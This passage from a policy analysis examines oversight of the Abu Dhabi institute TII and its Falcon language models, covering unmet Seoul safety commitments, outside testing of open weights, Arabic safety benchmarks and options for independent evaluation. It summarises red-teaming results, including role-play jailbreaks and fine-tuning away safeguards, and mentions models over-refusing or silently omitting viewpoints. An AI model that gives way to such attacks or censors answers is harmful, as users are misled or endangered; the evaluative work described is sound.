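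One clause says developers may keep sensitive details out of the public version if they share them with "trusted actors", including their home governments. This works differently for TII than for most signatories because the UAE's president also rules the emirate that owns TII, whereas OpenAI, for example, is not owned by its home government. A confidential report from TII might therefore never reach anyone without a stake in Falcon.

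TII missed the deadline. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public list of frameworks. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had not published one: TII, Mistral AI, Inflection AI and three Chinese companies. G42 had published its framework, as had Nvidia, which METR had earlier listed with TII as lacking one.

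The position does not seem to have changed since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies in June 2026, the same number as the December list, although METR may not have updated its count. By November 2026 there was still no public sign of a framework from TII. The institute may have an internal one. Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* describes the institute's work as spanning "AI safety, evaluation and deployment frameworks", but names no document that an outsider could read.

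Like TII, many other signatories fell short. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the deadline that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six of them an F and none better than a B-. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of twenty signatories without a framework that November. This matches METR's six plus IBM and Samsung, which had published documents of a different kind.

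No permanent body is responsible for following up with companies on what they promised to publish. The government hosting each summit provides the secretariat, so responsibility passes to a new host each time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a permanent secretariat to follow up with companies, and notes that checking whether they have published what they promised would be the easiest part of its work. The voluntary pledges from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi were about other things, mainly data on how people use AI and tests in more languages, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026).

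A safety framework from TII would not by itself have let outsiders check much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. Many commitments were too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the frameworks of the largest American developers "have weak teeth".

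*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that G42 went further by promising to commission outside reviews of whether it follows its own framework. Being based in Abu Dhabi therefore doesn't prevent a developer from being this open. But G42 may have had a stronger motive than TII. It had just received US$1.5 billion from Microsoft when it signed in Seoul, and it depends more visibly on American partners.

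### Whether a developer behind the frontier owes anything

The commitments are voluntary, so TII faces no penalty even if it has broken them. It could also argue that it has broken no promise, because every reference to a model in the text means a frontier model only. The text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

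No Falcon model of 2025 or 2026 fits that definition. TII compared Falcon H1R with open models of up to 47 billion parameters, not with the best closed ones. In October 2026, Al Bannai said TII had at first competed at the frontier and then turned more towards smaller, specialised models, according to Khaleej Times. On this reading, TII has no frontier models to assess, no thresholds that Falcon could plausibly reach and nothing to put in a framework. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives this reading some support because it describes the promise as one made by "leading AI developers" about their frontier models.

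If the definition excuses TII now, it also excused TII on the day it signed, and the signature never meant anything. TII's new model that month was Falcon2-11B, which was clearly weaker than GPT-4. TII can hardly have intended to sign a meaningless commitment. Al Bannai told TIME later in 2024 that he was working on a model to compete with GPT-4o, so the institute presumably signed expecting to return to the frontier.

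The promise to publish also seems to apply more to the organisation than to any one model. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, says that each company agreed to outline its thresholds in a published framework. Thresholds are most useful when a developer sets them before it has a model that might cross them. G42, Cohere and the South Korean company Naver all published frameworks, although few people would rank their models with the best from OpenAI or Google.

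The second reading seems better for the framework and the first for the rest. TII probably owed the public a document by February 2025, even a short one saying that Falcon was well below the frontier and how the institute would know if that changed. METR has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers, so TII would have had a starting point. TII probably does not owe a full assessment of severe risks for a 7-billion-parameter model of Emirati Arabic.

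The biggest weakness in TII's case is that it appears never to have publicly claimed the exemption. Each developer decides whether its own models count as frontier models, so outsiders can't tell whether TII considers itself exempt or is nearly two years late.

The signatories also promised "internal and external red-teaming", which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses. When Al Bannai called for independent reviews in October 2026, he was partly asking for something his institute had already agreed to for any frontier model it built.

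### What open weights let outsiders do

Falcon's weights are a more dependable source of information than the promise. A tester who downloads a model can ask it thousands of questions without TII's permission, and TII cannot see the questions, block the account or quietly change the model during the test. Another laboratory can repeat the test on the same version years later.

With the weights, researchers can also run tests that an ordinary user of a closed chatbot cannot. They can train a copy of the model on a few hundred harmful examples to see how quickly its safeguards disappear. Where TII releases both a base model and a version trained to answer questions, they can compare the two. If only the second avoids a subject, TII's later training is the likely cause.

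In practice, access takes money and skill. Maha Shahid, an independent researcher who tested Falcon3-7B, tried several times to run it on her own equipment, but it needed too much computing power, so she used a copy hosted by Nvidia. Falcon3-7B is one of TII's smaller models. The larger Falcon-180B needs a rack of expensive chips.

Outside testing also depends on whether testers are interested in a model. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with on trial risk assessments. Starting with the most powerful models makes sense, but it leaves the testing of Falcon to academics and competitors.

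### Tests for harmful answers

Researchers outside TII have built several tests of whether Arabic models give harmful answers. Their methods would also work on Falcon, but the scores need careful reading.

Safety test results depend heavily on how the answers are scored. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a rival family of Arabic models that G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence helped to create, uses about 5,800 Arabic prompts. Around 3,100 of them, written by 22 native speakers, concern risks specific to the Arab world. When the researchers read a sample of answers that the automatic judge had marked unsafe, they found many to be harmless.

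They therefore changed one of the judge's questions so that an answer passed if the model refused or gave an "unbiased, politically correct response" that attacked nobody it mentioned. This probably removed many false alarms, but a bland answer about a government's abuses could then pass as easily as an honest one, so the score is a poor measure of political slant.

Safety results also depend on the choice of judge. *SalamahBench* (2026) used several automatic judges to count successful attacks, meaning prompts that drew an unsafe answer. Among the models each judge scored, ALLaM 2, a Saudi model, had the lowest rate under two judges and the highest under a third. Under the third judge, rates ranged only from 0.8% to 2.0%, so even a very low rate for Falcon would be poor evidence that it is safer than a competitor.

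A very high refusal rate also makes a model less useful. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but couldn't help a doctor asking about the lethal dose of a painkiller. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) therefore counts refusals that have no clear safety reason, which made up 6.0% of the safe responses from Fanar, a Qatari model.

In the same study, results varied greatly with the method of attack. ALLaM gave safe responses 58% of the time overall, but 70% of its responses were unsafe when testers put the request inside a story or role-play. The regional models in the study were ALLaM, Fanar and Jais. A comparable test of Falcon would be more useful than another set of direct questions.

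TII has published its own safety test of Falcon H1R, its reasoning model, though it had not published one for the earlier Falcon-H1 family. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports an average score of about 98% across 81,970 prompts. One set had just 50 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, and scores on that set ranged from 80% to 90%, depending on which part of the output the researchers judged.

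None of these tests seems to cover what happens after someone deliberately trains away the safeguards, which is the main extra risk of releasing weights. The most detailed public figures on Falcon's harmful answers seem to come from TII itself, although TII's argument that open release brings extensive community testing is true in principle.

### How Falcon describes the Middle East

TII promotes Falcon partly as technology that understands the region. *Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) tested a version of that claim by comparing Falcon3-7B with OpenAI's GPT-4. Shahid took her idea from the literary scholar Edward Said, who argued that Western writing tends to treat the Middle East as a single, passive place that outsiders have to explain.

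Each of 140 prompts opened one four-turn English conversation with Falcon and one with GPT-4, for 280 conversations in total. Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, then scored every conversation on seven patterns, from 0 (the pattern is absent) to 3 (it shapes the whole answer). Falcon averaged 2.18 and GPT-4 averaged 1.73. Falcon scored worse in 104 of the 140 pairs and better in 21, and the rest were nearly equal.

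| Pattern | GPT-4 | Falcon3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Treating people in the region as passive | 1.52 | 2.48 |
| Treating the region as one uniform culture | 1.77 | 2.44 |
| Using Western frameworks as if they were neutral | 2.49 | 2.58 |
| Dismissing local forms of authority | 1.77 | 1.64 |

Shahid cautions that GPT-4 is a far larger model and that small models tend to write flatter, less qualified prose, which lowers their scores, so a Western model of Falcon's size might have done just as badly. No second person scored the answers, and the test did not cover Arabic, Falcon's main selling point. The result is reasonable evidence that building a model in Abu Dhabi does not by itself make its English answers less stereotyped, but weak evidence that Falcon is worse than its competitors.

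Falcon, a state-owned model, did better only on the pattern in the last row of the table. On this pattern, a model scores lower for using words such as "regime" or "strongman" unless it also addresses why people in the country might accept a ruler's authority. In one conversation about political debate, GPT-4 described participation in the Middle East as "restricted" and "state-controlled" and scored badly. Falcon presented citizens as active, treated appeals to national sovereignty as legitimate, and scored well.

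Falcon's answer may have been the more thoughtful one, but it is also roughly the answer a government might want from its model. A test like this cannot distinguish respect for a culture from deference to its rulers. The lead on this pattern was too small to be evidence that TII slanted the model.

### Political slant on the UAE itself

There appears to be no published test of how Falcon answers questions about the UAE government, which is surprising because Falcon's developer is part of that government. Research on other models suggests such a test would be worthwhile. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. Answers from DeepSeek, developed by a Chinese company, consistently supported the Chinese government, while the other models' answers mostly took the opposite side. Changing the language of the question shifted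 the answers more than any other method the researchers tried.

One study of a Chinese company suggests how to find out whether Falcon favours the UAE, starting with asking it the same questions in Arabic and English. The study doesn't show that Falcon has this bias. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes "hard" censorship, where a model openly refuses to discuss a subject, from "soft" censorship, where it answers but silently leaves out a point of view. Soft censorship is harder to notice because the user sees a fluent answer and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

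A tester could ask Falcon about DarkMatter, Al Bannai's former company, and see whether the answer mentions the hacking operation that Reuters reported. An omission would not prove much by itself, because a small model may never have learned about the company. The tester would need to ask a foreign model of the same size the same question, and ask Falcon about similar scandals elsewhere. Comparing Falcon's answers with those of its base version would also help show whether the model lacks the information or was trained to avoid it.

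Running a few hundred questions of this kind would cost very little. Academics in Abu Dhabi who depend on the council's grants may prefer not to do it, but a university in London or Beirut could do it without needing permission.

### What the weights cannot show

A model's weights do not include a list of its training texts. TII published part of the web text used to train its first models, but has described some later data only as a proprietary mixture. Researchers can test for a particular text by trying to make the model repeat it. If Falcon produced a real patient's record word for word, that would be strong evidence that the record was in the training data. A failed attempt would be weak evidence that it was absent, because models do not repeat most of what they were trained on and the right prompt may be hard to guess.

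Outsiders also cannot test models they have no access to. These would include any closed model that TII trains on hospital or company records, and any model it trained but decided not to release. A public launch doesn't always include the weights. According to WAM's *TII launches Falcon-Emirati alongside new Arabic AI models* (2026), Falcon-Emirati would be available through a chat platform. If TII offers it only there, testers will need an account, and TII will be able to see their questions and change the model between visits.

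The most serious uses are probably the hardest to check. Falcon is only one part of TACTICA AI's military software, for example. Someone with a downloaded copy of the model could show that it often confuses two similar vehicles, but not whether the software catches the error, whether the customer uses a specially trained version, or how long the operator has to object.

This can also make a system look worse than it is. AgentGuard, TII's planned filter for AI agents, would sit outside the model, so a ministry's agent might be much safer than the Falcon model inside it. An outsider with only the weights could not confirm either possibility.

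Model weights also contain no record of TII's internal discussions. If TII's engineers had found a privacy fault before a release, an outsider might find the same fault a year later without learning that TII had known.

### Foreign suppliers, partners and users

Some foreign organisations could ask for this missing information and make cooperation depend on the answer. They may not want to, since most of them deal with TII for reasons other than safety.

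| Outsider | What it could withhold | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Export licences for advanced chips | Security and trade |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | Trade |
| Nvidia | Chips, joint research, hosting | Trade |
| Foreign governments and companies that use Falcon | Their custom and endorsement | Control of their own data, service and, to some extent, safety |
| European Union | Access to its market | Safety and transparency |

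In principle, outsiders' strongest leverage is the supply of American chips. The United States requires a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to the UAE, mainly to keep China's armed forces from getting the chips or access to them. Typical conditions cover who owns the chips, who may use them and how the owner secures the building. An inspector checking those conditions could confirm that every chip was in place but would not find out whether Falcon leaks medical records.

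Washington could add safety conditions, but it also wants to sell chips, and it would be odd to risk a large deal over privacy tests for a small Arabic model. It also has less leverage over TII than over G42. Refusing new chips could stop TII from training a frontier model, but would do little to stop it from improving a 7-billion-parameter model on the machines it already has.

Amazon had similar influence over the first Falcon models, because TII trained them in Amazon's cloud. Amazon has signed the Seoul commitments and published its own framework, so it could reasonably have asked a customer using 4,096 chips at once for a risk assessment. There is no public evidence that it did. Cloud companies generally avoid looking into their customers' work, and customers have good reasons to appreciate this. Any influence Amazon had would also shrink if TII moved its training elsewhere.

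Nvidia is more closely involved. It sells the chips, has hosted Falcon3-7B, and in September 2025 announced a joint AI and robotics laboratory with TII in Abu Dhabi. Its engineers may well learn more about TII's methods than any outside tester. But a research partner normally signs a confidentiality agreement, and a company that hopes to sell more chips in the Gulf has little reason to publish a critical report. Nvidia could still require safety results before hosting a new Falcon model. If it withdrew a model instead, independent testers like Shahid would lose a cheap way to use it.

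Falcon's users have the most direct interest in its safety, since a bad answer would harm their own patients and citizens. They include the foreign governments that have signed deals to use Falcon and the French AI company LightOn. According to LeMagIT's *Falcon*, LightOn chose the model as a base for its "sovereign" appliances, which let customers keep control of their data.

These users have some leverage over TII because it released Falcon partly to win prestige, which would suffer if a foreign ministry dropped the model over a privacy fault. TII would lose little or no money if they left, since anyone can download most Falcon models for free. A ministry that wanted help adapting the model could also ask for test results in the contract. Whether any existing deals include such a term is not public. Governments that choose Falcon to avoid depending on American companies may lack the specialists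 to test it, in which case they would depend on TII instead.

The European Union is the only outsider in the table with a law that directly requires information about models like Falcon. Its AI Act requires developers that put a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of the content they used to train it. This requirement also covers open-source models, which are exempt from some of the Act's other requirements. It has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones.

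Outsiders would learn more about the "proprietary mixture" from a summary than from the weights, although the summary would not list individual web pages or patients. The law covers models that a company offers for free as part of its business. TII could argue that this does not describe a government research institute posting weights online, and the European Commission would then have to decide whether a model from Abu Dhabi was worth the dispute.

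## Ways to separate the two roles

Abu Dhabi could let TII go on building Falcon, and let Al Bannai go on speaking about AI, while giving someone else the job of judging whether Falcon is safe. Four arrangements would move it in that direction:

- ATRC's leaders disclose their interests and withdraw from decisions about their own models.
- An evaluator with a different patron and budget tests the models. A patron here means whoever appoints the head of a body and can dismiss them.
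- Another body takes over ATRC's policy functions.
- Foreign or private auditors test Falcon regularly and publish the results.

The government could combine these options, and none would require it to close ATRC. Switzerland, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have state-backed AI programmes that divide the work differently, and their experience gives some idea of which divisions work in practice.

### Disclosure and withdrawal

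ATRC's senior officials would list their posts and shareholdings in a public register and step aside from any decision in which they had a stake. For example, Al Bannai would not approve a Falcon release while he chaired EDGE, and he would not advise ministers on a testing rule that TII would have to follow.

This would cost very little money, but the government would lose Al Bannai's advice on the subject his organisation knows best. A softer version would keep him out of the decision but let him answer technical questions in writing, so that others could check his answers.

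ATRC's board could probably adopt such a rule without a new law. The founding law, as the Abu Dhabi Government published it, leaves the board's voting procedure to ATRC's internal regulations. It also applies the emirate's human resources laws to ATRC's employees, so they may already have to declare some interests. But a board rule would not cover Al Bannai's private advice to the President, and only the President could decide to do without that advice.

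South Korea has a legal rule of this kind. Article 9 of its AI Basic Act, in the amended text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), covers the exclusion and recusal of members of the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the country's main AI policy body. The council's current standing vice chairman, Ha Jung-woo, came from the internet company Naver, according to *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026).

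The more awkward conflict arose inside the science ministry. The President chose Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, as science minister (Ahn, 2025, *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*). LG and Naver both entered the ministry's competition to build a national AI model, which gives successful teams state-funded chips. In January 2026 the ministry ranked LG first and dropped Naver's cloud company, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*. Digital Today reported that Bae then defended the project on Facebook as "the minister in charge". There appears to be no public record of him withdrawing from decisions about LG.

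That is weak evidence of favouritism. Ha became the President's senior AI secretary in 2025, and his former employer still lost. LG came third of four in the second round, in August, when ten outside experts awarded 35 of the 100 points. But publicly stepping aside would have let Bae protect LG too, because no rival could have attributed its success to his old job.

ATRC could weaken a withdrawal rule by defining "own models" narrowly, so that the rule covered Falcon but not the services AI71 builds on it, or by handing the decision to a deputy who reports to Al Bannai. Sending the decision to the rest of the board might not help much, because most of the members listed in 2024 had other posts connected with AI. The founding law allows the board to form a committee of outsiders, which would be a better choice.

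### An evaluator under a different patron

With a separate evaluator, people who do not build Falcon would test it. To have much effect, the evaluator would need TII's own test results as well as the model, and TII would have to wait for the evaluator's decision before releasing a model, as ENEC had to wait for FANR's.

The government would have to pay for computers, some delay and perhaps a few dozen good engineers, whom TII would also want to hire.

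The Executive Council could set up an evaluator, but the Council is also ATRC's patron, so the evaluator would need to report to someone else. The ruler could make it report to him by law, as he does with the Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority, or the federal government could create one. Sheikh Mohamed would have ultimate authority over either one, but a federal evaluator would be further from ATRC's budget and board.

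The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence could take on the policy role, but it has also released models that compete with Falcon. Its founding law, published by the Government of Abu Dhabi in 2019, also places it under the Executive Council.

#### South Korea's AI Safety Institute

South Korea's AI Safety Institute suggests that an evaluator can have its own name and director without being very independent. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) describes the institute as part of ETRI, a state research institute under the science ministry. The same ministry chooses and funds the national models.

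ETRI was itself helping to build one of those models from August 2025, as part of a team led by the AI business of the games company NC. The ministry dropped that team in January 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). For about five months, ETRI therefore housed both developers of a competing model and the country's safety testers, though the two groups may have worked quite separately.

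The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. It published the models' names and the kinds of test, but hardly any results. 이 reports a view in the industry that the institute did not want to expose the gap between foreign models and those in the national project. This is only a suspicion, but a separate patron would help to remove such suspicions.

In June 2026 the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish as much as possible from then on unless the company refused. That is an improvement with a major weakness, because the developer with the worst results has the most reason to refuse.

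The institute had not tested any of the 42 models before release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), and South Korea had no legal channel for such testing. The AI Basic Act sets safety duties for the most powerful models. But officials believed in January 2026 that no existing model met the criteria, and they planned no investigations or penalties for at least a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000.

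*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by the American think tank ITIF, proposes changing the Act so that the institute can test models already in use and publish its findings. That would help with publication, but the institute would still have the same patron, and testing an open-weight model like Falcon after its release would be too late.

The ministry's interest in good results may soon grow. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports that after the August round, the ministry said it was considering giving its chips to one developer instead of several. With three teams, the ministry could lose one over a safety fault and still have a national model, but with only one, a fault found by its own testers could end the whole project. Abu Dhabi is already close to that position with Falcon, though G42 and the university also build models.

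The second-round scoring had no separate category for safety, although the state agency's benchmarks in the first round had covered it. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that the ministry published the detailed scores only after Motif Technologies, which it had eliminated, demanded them. TII is not in a contest where a losing company could demand the scores, so an evaluator in Abu Dhabi would need a firm duty to publish them.

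### Moving the policy functions

The Executive Council could use Article 4 of the founding law to take away ATRC's power to propose research policy. Another body would then draft the emirate's research strategy, including any rule on model testing, and ATRC could comment on the drafts like any other developer.

This would cost little, but the new body would need some engineers of its own, or it would still rely on TII to tell it what to write.

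It would also change less than it seems to. No item in Article 4 authorises ATRC to give speeches or hold summits, so the Executive Council would have no such power to transfer. Al Bannai would still advise the President and could keep his seat on AIATC.

AIATC would be a poor choice to take over the policy work, although it is the obvious candidate because it already makes AI policy for the emirate. The work would move from a body run by the head of one developer to a body where the heads of two, Al Bannai and G42's Peng Xiao, have seats. The federal AI and Data Authority would be more distant from ATRC, but an emirate's cabinet cannot give it work without federal agreement.

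#### Saudi Arabia: moving the model instead

Saudi Arabia separated the roles by moving the model out of the agency that handles policy. That agency, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), released a pilot version of ALLaM, its Arabic language model, in May 2023. SDAIA also issues AI guidance and enforces the kingdom's personal data law, so it was building a model while supervising part of what developers do.

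Middle East AI News reported in *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* that a new state-owned company, HUMAIN, took over the ALLaM brand and project in May 2025 but kept working with SDAIA. SDAIA's model developers also moved to HUMAIN, according to the outlet's *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite*.

The move probably put some distance between SDAIA and ALLaM. If SDAIA found today that ALLaM leaked personal data, it would be criticising a company's product rather than its own. But its officials might have to investigate recent colleagues over a model that SDAIA started.

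HUMAIN's owners are also still close to the state. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, has kept 51% of the company, and the state oil company Aramco has bought the other 49%, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *PIF and Aramco Complete HUMAIN Deal to Expand Saudi Arabia's AI Capabilities*. Aramco is investing about US$2.6 billion in cash in 2026, so it has more to lose from a bad test result. When HUMAIN began, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chaired both its board and SDAIA's, so the change of legal form that moved ALLaM to HUMAIN left it under the same patron.

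Outsiders may have lost some access to ALLaM. A small version was available for download in early 2025, but HUMAIN then made the larger ALLaM 34B available through a closed chat service. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* tested the model through that service and gave it high marks, including for safety.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN to Launch ‘Allam,’ the First Arabic AI Foundation Model* reports that HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the model's safeguards were about relevance and trust, not censorship. The article describes them as matching the region's cultural, social and political norms. An outside examiner could check whether a filter for political norms also blocks fair criticism of the government, which a state-owned company has less reason to do.

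In September 2026, HUMAIN planned to publish the weights of another Arabic model, humain-m3, once it passed safety tests, according to Sada El-Balad's *هيوماين السعودية تطلق نموذج الذكاء الاصطناعي humain-m3 المتخصص في اللغة العربية*. HUMAIN does not appear to have announced who would run the tests or decide whether the model passed. Amin called the company "completely independent" in Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*, but he meant that it owns its technology.

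#### Switzerland: a model built by universities

Switzerland gave model building to universities from the start, so it did not have to move it. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus, a family of open language models released in 2025, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The launch of Alps, a supercomputer with 11,000 advanced chips, prompted the decision to build Apertus, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a paper on how governments choose between buying and building AI models.

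The builders of Apertus wanted to respect the rights of people whose data they used and to let regions with less money reuse parts of the system. They published training code and data preparation scripts along with the weights, so outsiders can check much more about Apertus than about Falcon.

EPFL and ETH Zurich do not write Switzerland's AI laws or license developers. A researcher who found a fault in Apertus would therefore not be criticising the body that drafts the rules, whereas a researcher in Abu Dhabi might be. Swiss professors do advise their government, and the Apertus team hoped to set standards by example, but neither gives the universities an official role in deciding AI policy.

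Testing is less clearly separate. The technical report *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant from the supercomputing centre, a unit of ETH Zurich, so the builders and the funder overlap. No outside body appears to have had the power to hold back the release.

The Swiss arrangement relies heavily on academic freedom. Moving Falcon to a campus would not be enough to secure that freedom in Abu Dhabi, because universities there have ties to ATRC and the Executive Council. Abu Dhabi could more easily copy the Swiss practice of publishing training code and data scripts, which would not require any reorganisation.

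### Testing by foreign or private auditors

ATRC could hire outside auditors without anyone's permission, because its founding law lets the secretary general engage experts and consulting firms. Auditing is therefore the easiest of the four arrangements to start and to stop.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious audit as one in which auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, such as training records and the minutes of safety decisions. They would check whether the developer's claims were true and whether its practices met the relevant standards. In an audit of Falcon, they could ask who approved the latest release.

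Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is about the best that developers accept today, auditors rely more on what the company tells them than at higher levels. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice. The scheme is designed for developers within a year of the state of the art, so Falcon probably falls outside it, and a lighter audit would do.

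The main drawbacks of the audits are fees, staff time and the risk of exposing secrets. Abu Dhabi could limit the audits to the models TII releases to the public, which would exclude EDGE's military uses of Falcon.

Someone other than ATRC could require the audits. The Executive Council could make them a condition of ATRC's budget, or a large customer could require them in a contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include auditing in their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. If Abu Dhabi's health department bought only audited models, AI71 would need audits to sell to it, even without a general AI law.

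Foreign public institutes could also test Falcon. In *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026), Kim Myung-joo said South Korea would be willing to test models as a neutral third country if the United States and China ever needed one. He called this a hope for now, since his institute would first have to build its skills. He considered the UK's institute the most advanced, but it concentrates on frontier models and might not have much time for Falcon.

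Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can greatly influence the timing, scope and publication of such tests. ATRC could choose a lenient firm, order tests for privacy but not for cyberattacks, or schedule the audit for the month after a release. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait for a period before moving to or from a job at a developer. They also want reports to lapse when the model changes, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check.

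Even a published report can leave out what a customer most needs to know, such as which models were tested. In June 2026 the South Korean and Singaporean institutes released a joint study which found that AI agents could do their tasks well and still mishandle sensitive data. But the study called the models A, B and C, so a hospital could not tell whether it was using one of them.

Copying another country's rules could exempt most Falcon models from testing. Money Today reported that a White House meeting in August 2026 discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most advanced closed models before release. Officials and companies also discussed leaving out open-weight models. Under such a rule, TII could publish most Falcon models without a test because their weights are open, even though it cannot withdraw open weights after release.

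### An invented case: a Falcon model that helps with cyberattacks

This case is invented. No Falcon model is known to have behaved this way, and the current ones are probably too weak.

TII plans to release the weights of a much stronger Falcon in three weeks. Its testers ask 40 people with no hacking experience to break into a simulated company network. Nine of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with one of the 20 who work without it. TII has already sent launch invitations, and AI71 has a customer waiting.

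| Arrangement | Who learns of it | Who can delay the release | Who tells the public | Where the report can be buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present structure | TII's managers and probably Al Bannai | TII, Al Bannai or ATRC's board; the Executive Council if it hears in time | Nobody has to | In TII's files |
| Disclosure and withdrawal | TII's managers and whoever decides in Al Bannai's place | That substitute | Nobody has to | With a substitute who reports to Al Bannai |
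| Separate evaluator | The evaluator, if TII must hand over its results | The evaluator, if the law gives it that power | The evaluator | With its patron, or behind a security classification |
| Policy functions moved | TII's managers and probably Al Bannai | The same people as now | Nobody has to | In TII's files |
| Outside auditors | The auditors, if they test for cyberattacks before the release | Nobody new, unless a contract makes release depend on the audit | The auditors, if their contract allows it | In redactions or a narrow list of tests |

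At present, TII might well postpone the launch, because a cyberattack traced to Falcon would embarrass Abu Dhabi and Al Bannai could easily order the delay. But if he decided that the ban on misuse in Falcon's licence was protection enough, the testers would have no obvious outside body to go to, and ATRC's next quarterly report might come too late. TII could also say that its Seoul promises did not cover this model.

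If Al Bannai withdrew and left the decision to TII's chief executive, the chief executive would be judging her own institute's work. A committee of outsiders would have less at stake in the launch, but it could still make a bad decision. Unless the rules required the committee to publish its reasons, patients and companies would learn only that Al Bannai had not taken part.

An evaluator with the right powers could stop the release even if everyone at ATRC wanted to go ahead. It would need to see the testers' report, because a set of standard questions might miss what the nine beginners managed to do. An evaluator with only the South Korean institute's powers would probably fail, because it would receive the model after release and TII could refuse to let it publish the results.

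Moving ATRC's policy functions to another body would not affect this release. It might help months later, if the government considered requiring cyber tests and someone other than ATRC wrote the advice. But the new policy body could easily conclude that such tests were unnecessary if nobody had told it about this test. It would need a rule requiring developers to report serious findings.

If auditors last visited TII in spring and TII released a new model in autumn, their report would describe an older model, but TII could still quote it at the launch. A contract that required a new audit before each major release would prevent this.

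Some people in government might also want to keep the model for themselves. A security agency could ask TII to withhold the weights and classify the report itself. The public would be safer than if TII had released the model, but nobody outside would know that a state institute had built an effective hacking tool or who was using it. A civilian evaluator could probably do little about that.

The evaluator has good reasons not to publish everything at once, since a detailed report could teach attackers what to try. It could announce immediately that it had delayed a release over a cyber risk, and publish the details after a fixed period. If the period had no end date, the details could stay secret permanently without anyone deciding that they should.

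### Making the change last

The Executive Council could order much of this by resolution, by changing ATRC's functions or giving its board new duties. Sheikh Khaled probably still chairs both bodies, so he would be limiting an organisation he leads. He is also one of the few people who could make TII wait for an outside evaluator, and his support would matter greatly in the first dispute.

A resolution is quick, but a later one can reverse it. If the evaluator delayed an important launch, the Executive Council could return testing to ATRC under the same article that let it remove the policy work. An emirate law would be harder to undo, because only the ruler could repeal it. A federal law would put the decision outside Abu Dhabi's government, at least formally, and let the evaluator cover developers in the other emirates.
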